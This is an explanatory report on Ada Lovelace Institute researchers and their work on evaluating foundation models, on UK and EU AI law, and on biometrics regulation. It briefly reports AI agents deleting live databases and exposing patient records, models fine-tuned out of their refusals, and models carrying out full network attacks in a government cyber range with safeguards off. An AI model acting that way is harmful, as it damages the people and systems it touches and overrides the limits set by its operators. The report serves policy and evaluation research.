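# The public work of Ada Lovelace Institute researchers and alumni

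## The institute, five of its researchers and where they went

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research institute that studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for social research, set it up in 2018 and funds it. The institute's *Strategy 2025–28* lists eight founding partners: three learned societies (the British Academy, the Royal Society and the Royal Statistical Society); two philanthropic funders (Luminate and the Wellcome Trust); the Nuffield Council on Bioethics; the Alan Turing Institute, which researches data science and AI; and techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. The institute says it works independently of government and of technology companies, although techUK helped found it.

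The institute has offices in London and Brussels. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our work* lists four research domains. Emerging Technology & Industry Practice covers new products and the companies that make them. Law & Policy covers whether present and planned rules meet people's needs. Public Participation & Research aims to give people affected by AI a say in research and policy, and Society, Justice & Public Services covers the political choices behind public services. The institute has no legal powers, so it cannot inspect a company, order a product off the market or fine anyone. Its staff publish research, brief officials and politicians, and give evidence to parliaments, but they rely on others to act. In its strategy, the institute claims to have influenced the governance of biometrics (technologies such as facial recognition), the design of contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports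 during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the European Union's AI Act. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, because many groups try to influence the same law at the same time.

Five of the institute's researchers, Andrew Strait, Elliot Jones, Michael Birtwistle, Connor Dunlop and Reema Patel, worked on three ways of governing AI: testing models, making law and public deliberation. In public deliberation, members of the public hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. None of the five ran the institute, but Strait and Birtwistle were associate directors, the institute's title for heads of research areas.

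### Foundation models

Much of their work concerns foundation models, which are AI models that developers train on broad data so that they can do many tasks and other firms can build products on them. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A hospital's note-taking tool, a bank's customer-service assistant and a student's essay helper may all run on the same model, with each firm adding its own instructions, data and interface.

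This sharing makes foundation models awkward to govern. A program that screens job applications has one purpose, and an inspector can check whether it serves that purpose fairly. The developer of a foundation model cannot foresee every use, and the firm that builds on the model often knows little about how it was trained. Products built on the same model can also share its faults. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them act, such as by sending an email or making a payment. Many agents run on the same models, so a failure in one popular model affects every agent that depends on it.

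Stein, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Oxford, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated how much people use them. Tools that change something in the outside world, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The estimate is based on download counts, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, but the upward trend is clear. Stein warns that one bad update could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. The paper cites smaller accidents, in which agents deleted live databases and exposed patient records.

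The institute generally proposes that, at each step between a product's developer and its end user, whoever can best manage a risk should have both the duty and the incentive to do so. This requires several kinds of bodies with very different powers.

### Advising, testing and regulating

The Ada Lovelace Institute advises, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests, and the European Union's AI Office regulates. If a company is about to release a model that might help a novice break into computer networks, an adviser can publish a report arguing that somebody independent should check the model first, a tester can obtain the model and find out how much it helps, and a regulator can compel the company to act on the result.

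The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Job description* (2025) for a head of EU and global AI governance in Brussels shows what advising involves day to day. The role is 40% strategy, public representation and relationships with decision-makers in bodies such as the European Commission, Parliament and Council. Another 40% is responsive policy research, including consultation responses and commentary on legislation, and the rest is managing people and resources.

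Ministers established the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. By December 2025, its staff had studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Their methods ranged from computer-marked question sets to trials of how much a model helps people with a task. They found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, but AISI has no power to have them fixed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no legislation created AISI, and no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to hand over a model before release.

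The same paper argues that the change of name from "safety" to "security" took the concerns of civil society out of AISI's scope. That seems too strong as a description of AISI's research. Ten months after the renaming, AISI still gave a whole chapter of its trends report to effects on society, and reported that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The complaint is stronger when applied to who can contest AISI's choices, because AISI has no statutory basis and therefore no statutory duty to listen.

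The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, on which negotiators reached political agreement in December 2023. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) recommends that the AI Office and AISI work together where their tasks overlap but keep some work separate. Its reasons for caution include that AISI handles companies' proprietary information and that the AI Office is a regulator. These two facts are probably connected, because a company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a body that cannot punish it, though the company can also refuse.

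### The five researchers

The public record of the five careers is weakest on dates. The Ada Lovelace Institute's staff pages describe duties and past jobs but give no start dates, and profiles elsewhere often stay online long after a person has moved. AI Standards Hub's *Elliot Jones* places Jones at the institute but gives no date. Two speaker pages from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Michael Birtwistle* and *Connor Dunlop*, are more useful because they list conference sessions in 2025. Strait announced his own move. Daily Research News Online's *Ipsos MORI Hires Public Engagement Specialist* (2022) gives a firm date for one of Patel's moves, but her later work appears in undated profiles such as Tech Policy Press' *Reema Patel*.

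| Person | Earlier work | Post and years at the institute | Main subject | Latest confirmed job and date of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Strait | Google; DeepMind | Associate Director, emerging technology and industry practice; start date unknown, to spring 2025 | Industry practice and the oversight of new AI systems | AISI, leading work on societal resilience; his own notice of a start on 14 April 2025 |
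| Elliot Jones | Demos | Senior Researcher; probably from 2020, end date unknown | Evaluation of foundation models and their use in the public sector | Senior Researcher at the institute; AI Standards Hub, undated |
| Michael Birtwistle | Law Society; NCVO; Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Associate Director, Law & Policy; start date unknown, in post in 2025 | Law and regulation of AI and data | The same post; IAPP, with sessions in 2025 |
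| Connor Dunlop | EU public affairs; UN Refugee Agency; The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies | European Public Policy Lead, also EU and Global Governance Lead; in post by about the end of 2023 | EU law on general-purpose AI | European Public Policy Lead; IAPP, with a session in 2025 |
| Reema Patel | Royal Society of Arts; Involve; New Local Government Network | Founding team, later Head of Public Engagement; 2018 to about January 2022 | Public deliberation on data and AI | Ipsos MORI, Daily Research News Online, January 2022; then Elgon Social and the ESRC Digital Good Network, Tech Policy Press, undated |

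Before he began studying the industry, Strait worked in it. At Google he developed rules for moderating content such as hate speech, terrorist material and child safety violations on the company's platforms. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, he managed internal ethics projects and oversaw partnerships with outside organisations. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists among his work *Safety first?*, a blog post of 17 May 2024 on the role the AI Safety Institute should have in British governance as a whole. He was due to start work at the AI Safety Institute eleven months later. He is the only one of the five with a recorded move from advising to testing.

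Jones had worked at Demos, a London think tank, on online disinformation, advertising transparency and the bill that became Britain's online safety law. His page at the Ada Lovelace Institute features pieces on the NHS contact-tracing app and on the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020, after the pandemic stopped exams. These subjects suggest that he was writing for the institute by 2020. If so, he was already there when he held a summer fellowship in 2022 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He also led research at the institute on vaccine passports and on public broadcasters' recommendation systems, and later turned to foundation models. No reliable dated source shows whether he has left the institute or, if so, which employer he joined.

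Birtwistle's background is in law and government. He worked on civil justice at the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, and on charities that deliver public services at NCVO, which represents voluntary organisations. He then led the regulatory work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and wrote its *AI Barometer*. The latest items on his Ada Lovelace Institute page are a report and a briefing of 29 May 2025 on a legal framework for biometric technologies. His two conference sessions that year covered biometrics and liability for AI. He was therefore still at the institute well into 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether he remains there at the end of 2026.

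Birtwistle's page and Strait's both feature *New rules?*, an October 2024 report on what AI regulation can learn from other high-tech sectors. Most of the institute's reports have several authors, so a recommendation in one of them is good evidence of the institute's position but weaker evidence of what any one researcher, such as Birtwistle or Strait, would argue alone.

Before joining the institute, Dunlop worked in EU public affairs, representing organisations to lawmakers, and led his team's work on the AI Act and the proposed AI Liability Directive, according to his Ada Lovelace Institute page. The European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute* lists him as the institute's European Public Policy Lead in Brussels. The interview covers Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and plans for 2024, so it probably dates from around the end of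 2023. OECD's *Connor Dunlop* gives a broader title, EU and Global Governance Lead, and describes research on general-purpose AI, from assessment before sale to monitoring after release.

The institute drew up the Brussels job description quoted above in August 2025 and advertised the post on a two-year contract, with applications closing on 8 September (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025). The title, Head of EU and Global AI Governance, is close enough to Dunlop's to suggest a replacement, but the job description names no previous holder, and an employer may also advertise because it wants a more senior post or different terms. No reliable source confirms that Dunlop left, or gives a date or a new employer.

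Patel was the first of the five to be involved with the institute. She joined the Nuffield Foundation in 2018 on the team that established it, according to Response-ability.tech's *Reema Patel*, and later profiles call her a co-founder. She had already led the Citizens' Economic Council at the Royal Society of Arts, which involved members of the public in economic policy and influenced how the Bank of England consults them. Research Live's *Ipsos Mori appoints new head of deliberative engagement in the UK* credits her with setting up the institute's public engagement practice and helping to build a team of more than 20 people over four years. Her projects there dealt with what the public expects of those who use facial recognition, health data and contact tracing, so she was working on public expectations of biometrics years before Birtwistle's 2025 report on the law.

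In January 2022 the polling company Ipsos MORI announced Reema Patel as its head of deliberative engagement. She later worked at Elgon Social, the research firm she founded, according to People Powered's *Reema Patel*. CSaP's *Reema Patel*, a profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, also lists a post as policy lead at the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's public funder of social science. She was a co-investigator at the Digital Good Network, which the ESRC supports, and led its policy engagement, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Reema Patel*. The profiles are undated, so the order of the later posts is uncertain, and she may have held several at once. Her projects since Ipsos include a global citizens' assembly and Public Voices in AI, which the Ada Lovelace Institute also lists among its projects.

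## Testing foundation models before and after release

Strait and Jones both worked on whether tests can show that a foundation model is safe. Jones co-wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's fullest answer, *Under the radar?* (July 2024). It concluded that tests can provide useful information about a model, but that tests alone cannot establish that the model, or a product that uses it, is safe in real conditions.

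Between January and April 2024 the researchers interviewed 16 people from model developers, testing companies, universities and civil society groups, and reviewed the published research. In August, Jones discussed the work on the podcast of Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security (Frazier, Jones and Patja, *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing*, 2024). Many interviewees had wanted to stay off the record, he said, so readers cannot tell which company a complaint is about. Sixteen interviews are enough to find out what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often. The government's culture department funded the project through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Evaluation of foundation models*, the project followed the funder's initial hypotheses and requests, though the findings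 are not the department's views.

### Benchmarks and red teams

Interviewees talked mostly about two methods. One was benchmarking, which means scoring a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks so that people can compare models from different companies. MMLU, a prominent benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including medicine and European history, and a computer can mark the answers. Researchers did not originally develop benchmarks as safety tests, however, and several interviewees thought developers chose the popular ones mainly out of convenience.

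Red teaming means having people attack a system to find its flaws. In an exercise at the Royal Society, 40 postgraduates in health and climate science took on roles such as a profiteer or a Good Samaritan, and tried to get a model to produce scientific disinformation. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red team can follow up an answer that suggests a flaw. But experts are scarce and expensive, and different teams' results are hard to compare. The team also has to know what it is looking for. One interviewee contrasted weapons, where experts at least understand the threat, with discrimination, where a harmful answer is much harder to define.

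Ada Lovelace Institute researchers sorted the problems with testing into three groups. The theoretical problems come from the generality of the models. Nobody can list all the uses of a foundation model, and there is no theory like the one engineers have for aircraft to explain why a result in one setting should hold in another. The implementation problems involve money, staff and the models' sensitivity to small changes in wording. Jones told Frazier and colleagues that even a widely used public benchmark had taken a few engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a couple of months to set up.

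The social and policy problems concern who gets access to a model, who designs the tests and whether anyone acts on the results. According to Jones, the researchers asked almost all their interviewees whether they involved the people a model might affect, and nearly all said no. He thought this mattered because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and he did not want to leave that to developers or a few officials. More money would help with implementation, but the researchers did not expect it to solve the other two groups of problems.

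### How a test can mislead

A model's training data may include questions from the tests used to evaluate it, which can inflate its score. Suppose a model can work out 60% of the answers on a test, and its training data included 30% of the questions with their answers. If it has memorised those, it will score 72%: 30 points from memory and 42 from the questions that were new to it. An outsider who cannot see the training data cannot tell how many points came from memory, and the developer may struggle to as well because the data sets are enormous. Test questions can get into the training data by accident, for example when users type them into a chatbot and the company later trains on their conversations.

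A developer can also run many tests and publish only the flattering results, which can mislead even if every published score is correct. Some developers had reported scores that relied on asking the questions in unusual ways, and outside researchers sometimes got lower scores for the same models. Interviewees worried that companies would also hire whichever outside evaluator they expected to be most lenient, or keep control over what the evaluator could publish.

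Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of data, as a law firm might do to make a model better at contracts. It can easily undo the training that made a model refuse dangerous requests, and developers find it hard to predict when it will. A test of the original model may therefore be a poor predictor of how the product behaves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, a May 2024 post that the institute lists among Strait's work, raised the related worry of a "bait-and-switch" in government testing, in which officials might examine one version of a model while billions of people use another.

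Even an honest test of the right version of a model may measure the wrong thing. Jones gave the example of a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. A high score shows that a model has stored the knowledge, but Jones told Frazier and colleagues that nobody knew whether somebody could use it to cause mass casualties. Tests can also miss harms. One study in the institute's review found that a model that passes a test for explicit racism may still judge people by their dialect.

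Jones proposed combining tests with post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting information after release on how people use a system and what harm it does. With enough records of test results and monitoring, researchers could learn which test scores tend to precede which harms. In 2024 they had no such records, so he thought test results could only be "indicative".

### What officials can do with the results

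Thirteen of the 16 interviewees said that a test can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. This helps explain how the Ada Lovelace Institute ranked three official uses of the tests that existed in 2024. Exploration came first, in which a government with no particular suspicion uses tests to see where risks may be emerging. Investigation came second. A regulator who suspects that a chatbot marks down job applicants with foreign names can send it identical CVs under different names, and Jones thought that tests of this kind already worked well. Licensing, in which a model must pass before anyone can sell it, came last. If a pass is worth a lot of money, companies will train their models to pass, and the results will become unreliable, as they do when an exam paper leaks.

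The same researchers who ranked licensing as the least workable use of tests also wanted regulators to have the power to block a release. These positions are compatible because a regulator can block a product on good evidence of danger without setting a pass mark or certifying that other products are safe. This still leaves the harder problem of deciding how much danger is too much. Most interviewees who discussed thresholds doubted that anyone could set meaningful ones outside a narrow use.

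The researchers based their case for compulsion on what companies had done with their own test results. Companies had adjusted training and added filters, and OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 for more red teaming, but bad results rarely stopped a project. One interviewee said that some companies deliberately avoided testing so that nobody could hold them responsible if flaws came to light later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had begun to publish policies that tied their decisions to test results. Interviewees welcomed these policies but wanted more precise limits and outside checks. The researchers contrasted this with the US Federal Trade Commission, which had made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete its facial recognition models and banned it from using the technology for five years.

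Strait was just as doubtful about companies' voluntary efforts. As a member of an expert panel for MIT Sloan Management Review, he strongly disagreed that organisations were expanding their management of AI risks enough, for three reasons. First, there were no settled methods, and the growing number of auditing tools had not led to much action after an audit. Second, mostly well-resourced organisations were making the effort, because no regulation required it. Third, it was unclear whether their efforts had reduced the risk. His vote was about organisations in general, so it is only indirect evidence of his view of the few companies that build foundation models.

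### Testing by invitation

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) test their newest models before release. An Ada Lovelace Institute post cited press reports that, by May 2024, three of the four had failed to do so. Where AISI did get access, its staff could usually send a model questions but could not see its training data. The post called for laws that would let AISI demand models, training data and documents, and let AISI and other regulators block unsafe releases.

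Jones was more sympathetic to the companies' hesitation. A leak of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make it work, could cost its developer a fortune. He also described a collective action problem to Frazier and colleagues. If one company volunteers and the testers publish the faults they find, that company looks bad, though its untested rivals probably have the same faults. Each company so has a reason to wait for the others. A legal duty on all of them would remove the disadvantage of going first, which is a better argument for compulsion than any company's bad faith.

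*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which staff at the AI Security Institute wrote before it was renamed in 2025, describes a test as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable. The staff thought the science too young to give confident assurances of safety, and they never claimed that they could certify a model. They aimed to check companies' claims independently, help developers fix weaknesses and keep the government informed. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* adds that only governments can run tests that depend on national security secrets, which is a reason for a public body to do this work.

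AISI staff planned to test models in stages. Automated tests are broad and take a few days, but they do not resemble real use, and AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. If the results are worrying, the next stage is one or two weeks of manual testing, including some red teaming. If those results are also worrying, experts may spend several weeks on the model and may run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with AI and with existing tools such as an internet search.

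AISI and its critics largely agreed about what tests could establish but differed over what should follow. *Safety first?* called testing "meaningless" without the power to keep dangerous models off the market. This went too far, because testing can be used for exploration, which doesn't require that power. Two months later, *Under the radar?* put exploration at the top of its list.

### What had changed by 2026

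On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can practise attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's engineers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

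This is much stronger evidence than a quiz score. Jones complained in 2024 that tests measured stored knowledge without showing whether anyone could apply it. On Zero Energy, the models themselves applied it to carry out a whole attack. Chance is also an implausible explanation for 12 successes in 12 runs, which would happen less than one time in 20 if the runs were independent and the true success rate were below about 78%.

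That figure is for one network, though, and nobody was defending it. In a real company, security staff might notice the intruder, disconnect machines and change passwords, but the test didn't measure how often they would do so in time. A setup error had also given the model a head start. AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, but they are on in the version the public gets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests of attempts to trick GPT-6 Astra into helping with forbidden cyber work, the model refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not refuse the remaining one in 12 or so, and an attacker can try again, although OpenAI also monitors accounts that it considers risky. The result on Zero Energy therefore shows what the model can do to a fairly secure network that nobody is watching, not how likely a criminal with an ordinary account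 would be to break into a particular company.

Results were more mixed in tests on real products. The security firm Irregular tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

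Tests can still overstate a model's ability if it has seen the questions before. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, but 39.0% on a version that uses only software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory may account for part of the gap, but the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the 61-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much the model had memorised.

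Some of the gaps the Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 have begun to close. Its researchers had complained that safety tests mostly covered text and English. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in five languages and in both speech and text. Access has also improved, at least in this case. AISI could test OpenAI's strongest models with their safeguards off, which it could hardly have done without the company's help, though OpenAI was still free to refuse.

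The response to Zero Energy also shows that a test can prompt a useful warning even if no one can stop the model's release. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Watching how people use AI

Some harms cannot appear in tests before release because they depend on what millions of people do with a model. The AI Security Institute's societal resilience team, which Strait joined in April 2025, focuses on these harms. That July, the team set out its agenda in *Navigating the uncharted*, arguing that the greatest risks of new technologies usually come from how people deploy and adopt them, and that reliable data on the use of advanced AI was lacking.

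The team has four priorities: overreliance on AI, emotional dependence on it, fraud and other crime, and financial instability. Overreliance means trusting a system more than it deserves, and it shows why testing the model alone is not enough. A model that is right 95% of the time may do more harm than one that is right 70% of the time if its users have stopped checking its answers. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found very few direct tests for overreliance. One proposal was to watch people choose a job candidate with a model's help, count how often they questioned its recommendation, and measure how far it swayed them when it was wrong. Emotional dependence probably takes longer to develop than any such experiment lasts. Fraud depends on what criminals adopt. The AI Security Institute now lists criminal misuse as a separate research area. Financial instability could come from many AI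 agents moving money at once.

For questions like these, researchers need surveys, interviews and records of use as well as experiments. They can also monitor the tools that developers publish for agents, as Stein did. Most developers connect tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and publish them in small packages called servers. Stein searched two public sources, found 73,338 possible servers and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools, and agreed with the model about four times in five.

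The share of action tools rose even more steeply among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71% in 16 months. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser. Besides the usual doubts about download counts, the estimate is limited because Stein had download figures for only a fifth of the servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. A server with eight action tools and two reading tools therefore counts as 80% action, even if people downloaded it only for the reading tools.

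A narrower count may be more useful to a financial regulator. The number of servers with tools that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. AISI developed the monitor with the Bank of England so that officials could see such a trend early and ask companies about it. Stein is the study's only author and thanks Strait for extensive advice. In the acknowledgements, Stein also mentions joint work with an Elliot Jones, apparently at the Bank of England, but does not make clear whether this is the Elliot Jones who co-wrote *Under the radar?*.

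The study covers only part of the monitoring that Jones called for in 2024, because it tracks use and not harm. Nobody can yet compare its figures with a model's test scores to see which scores predicted harm. The method may also not stay useful for long. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent with a browser can book a train or empty an account, and the download count doesn't show which it did. Stein expects the monitoring to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them. The share of new servers showing signs that an AI coding agent had helped to write them rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% by February 2026.

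## Law for AI in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The AI Security Institute tests the models that companies agree to hand over, and Stein's monitor counts publicly visible downloads, but neither gives a government the right to demand anything. Michael Birtwistle has argued for binding rules in Britain, which still had no general law on AI at the end of 2026. Connor Dunlop worked on the AI Act in Brussels while the EU was negotiating it.

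### Birtwistle's case for binding rules

In March 2023 the British government set out its plans in a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. Birtwistle probably wrote his New Statesman article, *The government must move more quickly on AI regulation*, in response. It is undated, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Law & Policy* page mentions a piece in that magazine as a follow-up to the institute's first reaction. Birtwistle welcomed ministers' ambition to make Britain a technology "superpower", and compared AI to cars, which nobody would design without road safety laws. The comparison works because those laws bind manufacturers as well as drivers. It is weaker as a guide to what to test, because a car has one main use and a general-purpose model has thousands.

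On 7 February 2024, when the government responded to the consultation on its plans, he called its approach "all eyes, no hands" in a statement from the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024). He said the government had built up staff to watch for risks, including at the new AI Safety Institute, but had not given itself the power to prevent harm or react well afterwards. He compared the £10 million of new money for regulators with the hundreds of millions of pounds a year that Britain spends on safety in other critical industries. The Civil Aviation Authority alone has revenue of about £140 million.

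Ministers had said they might legislate once certain conditions were met. Birtwistle thought this risked being too late, because a bill would take a year or more to become law, and in about that time ChatGPT had gone from a niche product to one with a mass audience. He didn't want to wait for a scandal like the one at the Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the conviction of hundreds of innocent people. He also said the evidence showed only hard rules would make companies comply. The statement cited no such evidence, but within three months the press reported that most of the companies that had promised AISI early access had not provided it.

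### The gap above the regulators

Birtwistle gave his fullest public account of AI regulation in Britain to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 29 October 2025. He said that Britain did regulate AI, "but only incidentally and not well" (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025, uncorrected transcript). Most British regulators oversee a sector or a type of harm, and few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, hosting or selling a model.

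Suppose an employer buys a program to rank CVs, and the general-purpose model underneath it marks women down. Equality law applies to the employer, but the employer can't inspect the model and may not have the expertise to find the fault. The developer is best placed to fix the fault, but there is no recruitment regulator to make it do so. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has said that its funding limits what it can do about AI. The regulator of medicines and medical devices can look back along the supply chain, but Birtwistle said that most other regulators could not.

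His two main recommendations were to put duties on the firms that build the technology, backed by powers to take products off the market, and to give existing regulators more money and wider powers. He also wanted to change liability rules to give companies a financial reason to manage risks after a sale, and suggested using public purchasing for the same purpose.

Sir Desmond Swayne, a member of the committee, asked whether it was better to regulate in uncertainty or to wait and risk acting too late. Another witness, Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton, had already mentioned an argument that it is sometimes good to be second. Birtwistle replied that current risks such as discrimination were well understood, and that Parliament did not need to settle every detail at once. He said Parliament could start with requirements that any future system would need, such as transparency from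 the largest companies. It could set up institutions first and let them write the standards later, as it had for self-driving vehicles, and give regulators a reserve power to remove products. This is a better answer than the comparison with cars, because it does not require knowing in advance which tests a model should pass.

He also cited a survey in which 72% of people said that regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up 10 percentage points in two years. This is evidence of demand for rules in general, but not for any particular rule that Parliament might write.

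### Facial recognition as a test case

Biometric technologies identify people, or infer things about them, from their bodies and behaviour. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing police cameras with a watchlist. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully. The court found that individual officers had too much discretion, and that the criteria for where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist were unclear.

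The institute's report *An eye on the future* (29 May 2025) examined what had filled the gap since then. According to Computer Weekly's *UK biometric surveillance exists in ‘legal grey area’*, it found a patchwork of voluntary guidance and standards from regulators, police bodies and the government, with no formal incentive for anyone to check compliance. The guidance met only some of the court's demands, according to Biometric Update, and the legal position of permanent camera installations was especially unclear. Live facial recognition by the police was still the most closely governed use of biometrics in the country. Shops that scan for known shoplifters and schools that take fingerprints for lunch payments had even less oversight.

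The institute proposed a single law with duties that increase with risk, as in the EU's AI Act. An independent regulator would enforce it and work with the police to write a code of practice on when they may use facial recognition, including on recorded footage. The law would also cover private companies, because rules for the police alone could encourage them to outsource surveillance to firms with fewer obligations. It would apply to systems said to detect emotion or truthfulness, which Birtwistle told the human rights committee are a problem whether or not they are accurate.

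Birtwistle's institute profile features the report but does not show which parts, if any, he drafted. Nuala Polo, the institute's UK public policy lead, spoke for it in Computer Weekly. Birtwistle made the report's two central demands under his own name in a letter to the Guardian, calling for a law covering all biometric surveillance and an independent regulator to enforce it.

The Home Office replied that police forces already had to comply with existing legislation. Birtwistle answered this kind of argument by saying that unclear law also holds back useful technology. When a committee member pointed out that London's Metropolitan Police had praised facial recognition, he said that many other forces were privately nervous about making human rights judgements that should be made nationally. Outsiders can't check private remarks, but he said the government was about to consult on regulation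 for this reason, five years after the court's ruling.

### Dunlop and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI and puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those in education or the courts. Some other systems must meet transparency rules, but it leaves most systems alone. This design suited products with one purpose. In *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations*, an interview published on 1 October 2023, Dunlop told Hendrix (2023) that the Commission had first expected to regulate general-purpose models through the firms that used them for high-risk work. But a start-up that builds on somebody else's model may have no access to the model's training data, so it can't meet the Act's rules on data.

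By then the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were negotiating the final text. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) set out what the institute wanted from them in five areas. The briefing lists Dunlop as the contact and names no author, but he went through all five areas in the interview.

Dunlop wanted a central AI Office because national regulators had struggled to enforce the EU's data protection law, and smaller countries feared they lacked the expertise for AI. Large developers would help pay for the office, as drug companies provide 80% of the European Medicines Agency's funding. He opposed an exemption for open-source models, which developers publish for others to download and change, because companies such as Meta released them out of commercial interest. He also opposed new filters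 on the high-risk category that would let companies decide the rules did not apply to them. OpenAI had objected to having its models classed as high-risk, and Dunlop partly sided with the company, agreeing that some of the risk comes from where people use a model.

The table compares the main requests with the Act as it became law in 2024.

| Area | Main requests | Result in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
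| Central regulator | An AI Office, partly funded by a levy on large developers | Office created; no levy |
| Foundation models | Notice of large training runs; independent audit before sale; no open-source exemption | Notice required for the largest models; developers may do their own testing; lighter duties for most open-source models |
| Outside inspection | Access for approved researchers; a European benchmarking institute | The Commission may appoint independent experts; no general right of access for researchers and no institute |
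| High-risk list | No new filters; a way to update the list | Filters added; the list can be updated |
| People affected by AI | Rights to complain and to an explanation; impact assessments; a citizens' assembly or standing panel | Both rights included, with limits; assessments required of public bodies and some companies; no assembly or panel |

The institute has said that the Act adopted, in some form, over half of the 18 recommendations it made in 2022. That count does not cover the 2023 briefing. A "yes" in the table does not prove that the institute influenced the Act, because many of its requests endorsed proposals that the European Parliament had already made. The institute went further than Parliament by asking for an independent audit of every foundation model before sale, but the Act does not require one.

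Birtwistle still urged governments to approve the deal. In an Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) statement of 30 January, he called it a workable compromise and warned that a delay would force the EU to start again. Dunlop was more worried about the code of practice setting out the duties of general-purpose developers. He told the European AI & Society Fund that it looked likely to be voluntary and led by industry, and he wanted further legislation to make it binding.

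### Checks before sale

Dunlop bases his argument for independent audits on a comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. He and Merlin Stein, who later built the monitor of agent tools, set out the comparison in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (13 December 2023), after interviews with 20 experts.

The paper follows an imaginary product, software that guides a robotic arm to a patient's vein, through the FDA's process. The developer first keeps records of the data and algorithms and works out how risky the product is, which determines how much evidence the FDA will want. Software usually skips the animal tests that a new drug would go through next. Before any trial on people, the developer and the FDA agree on what the trial will measure. In the example, 15 clinics try the software on 50 patients each, with a target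 of 98% accuracy. FDA staff review the results and decide whether the company may sell the product. After that, the company must report failures, and the FDA can inspect its data and systems.

Agreeing the measure in advance stops a developer from running many tests and publishing only the best result. The FDA also places the burden of proof on the company, so a lack of evidence keeps a product off the market.

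Stein and Dunlop would apply this to foundation models in stages. A developer would tell the regulator before a large training run, and document the model and its data. Before release, independent auditors would examine the model, and the regulator would decide whether it could go on sale. The 2023 briefing also called for a gradual release, so that problems would show up among a small number of users first. A company that wanted to use the model for a risky purpose such as medical diagnosis would need a second approval, from the regulator for that field. After release, companies would report accidents and near misses, and would have to restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful.

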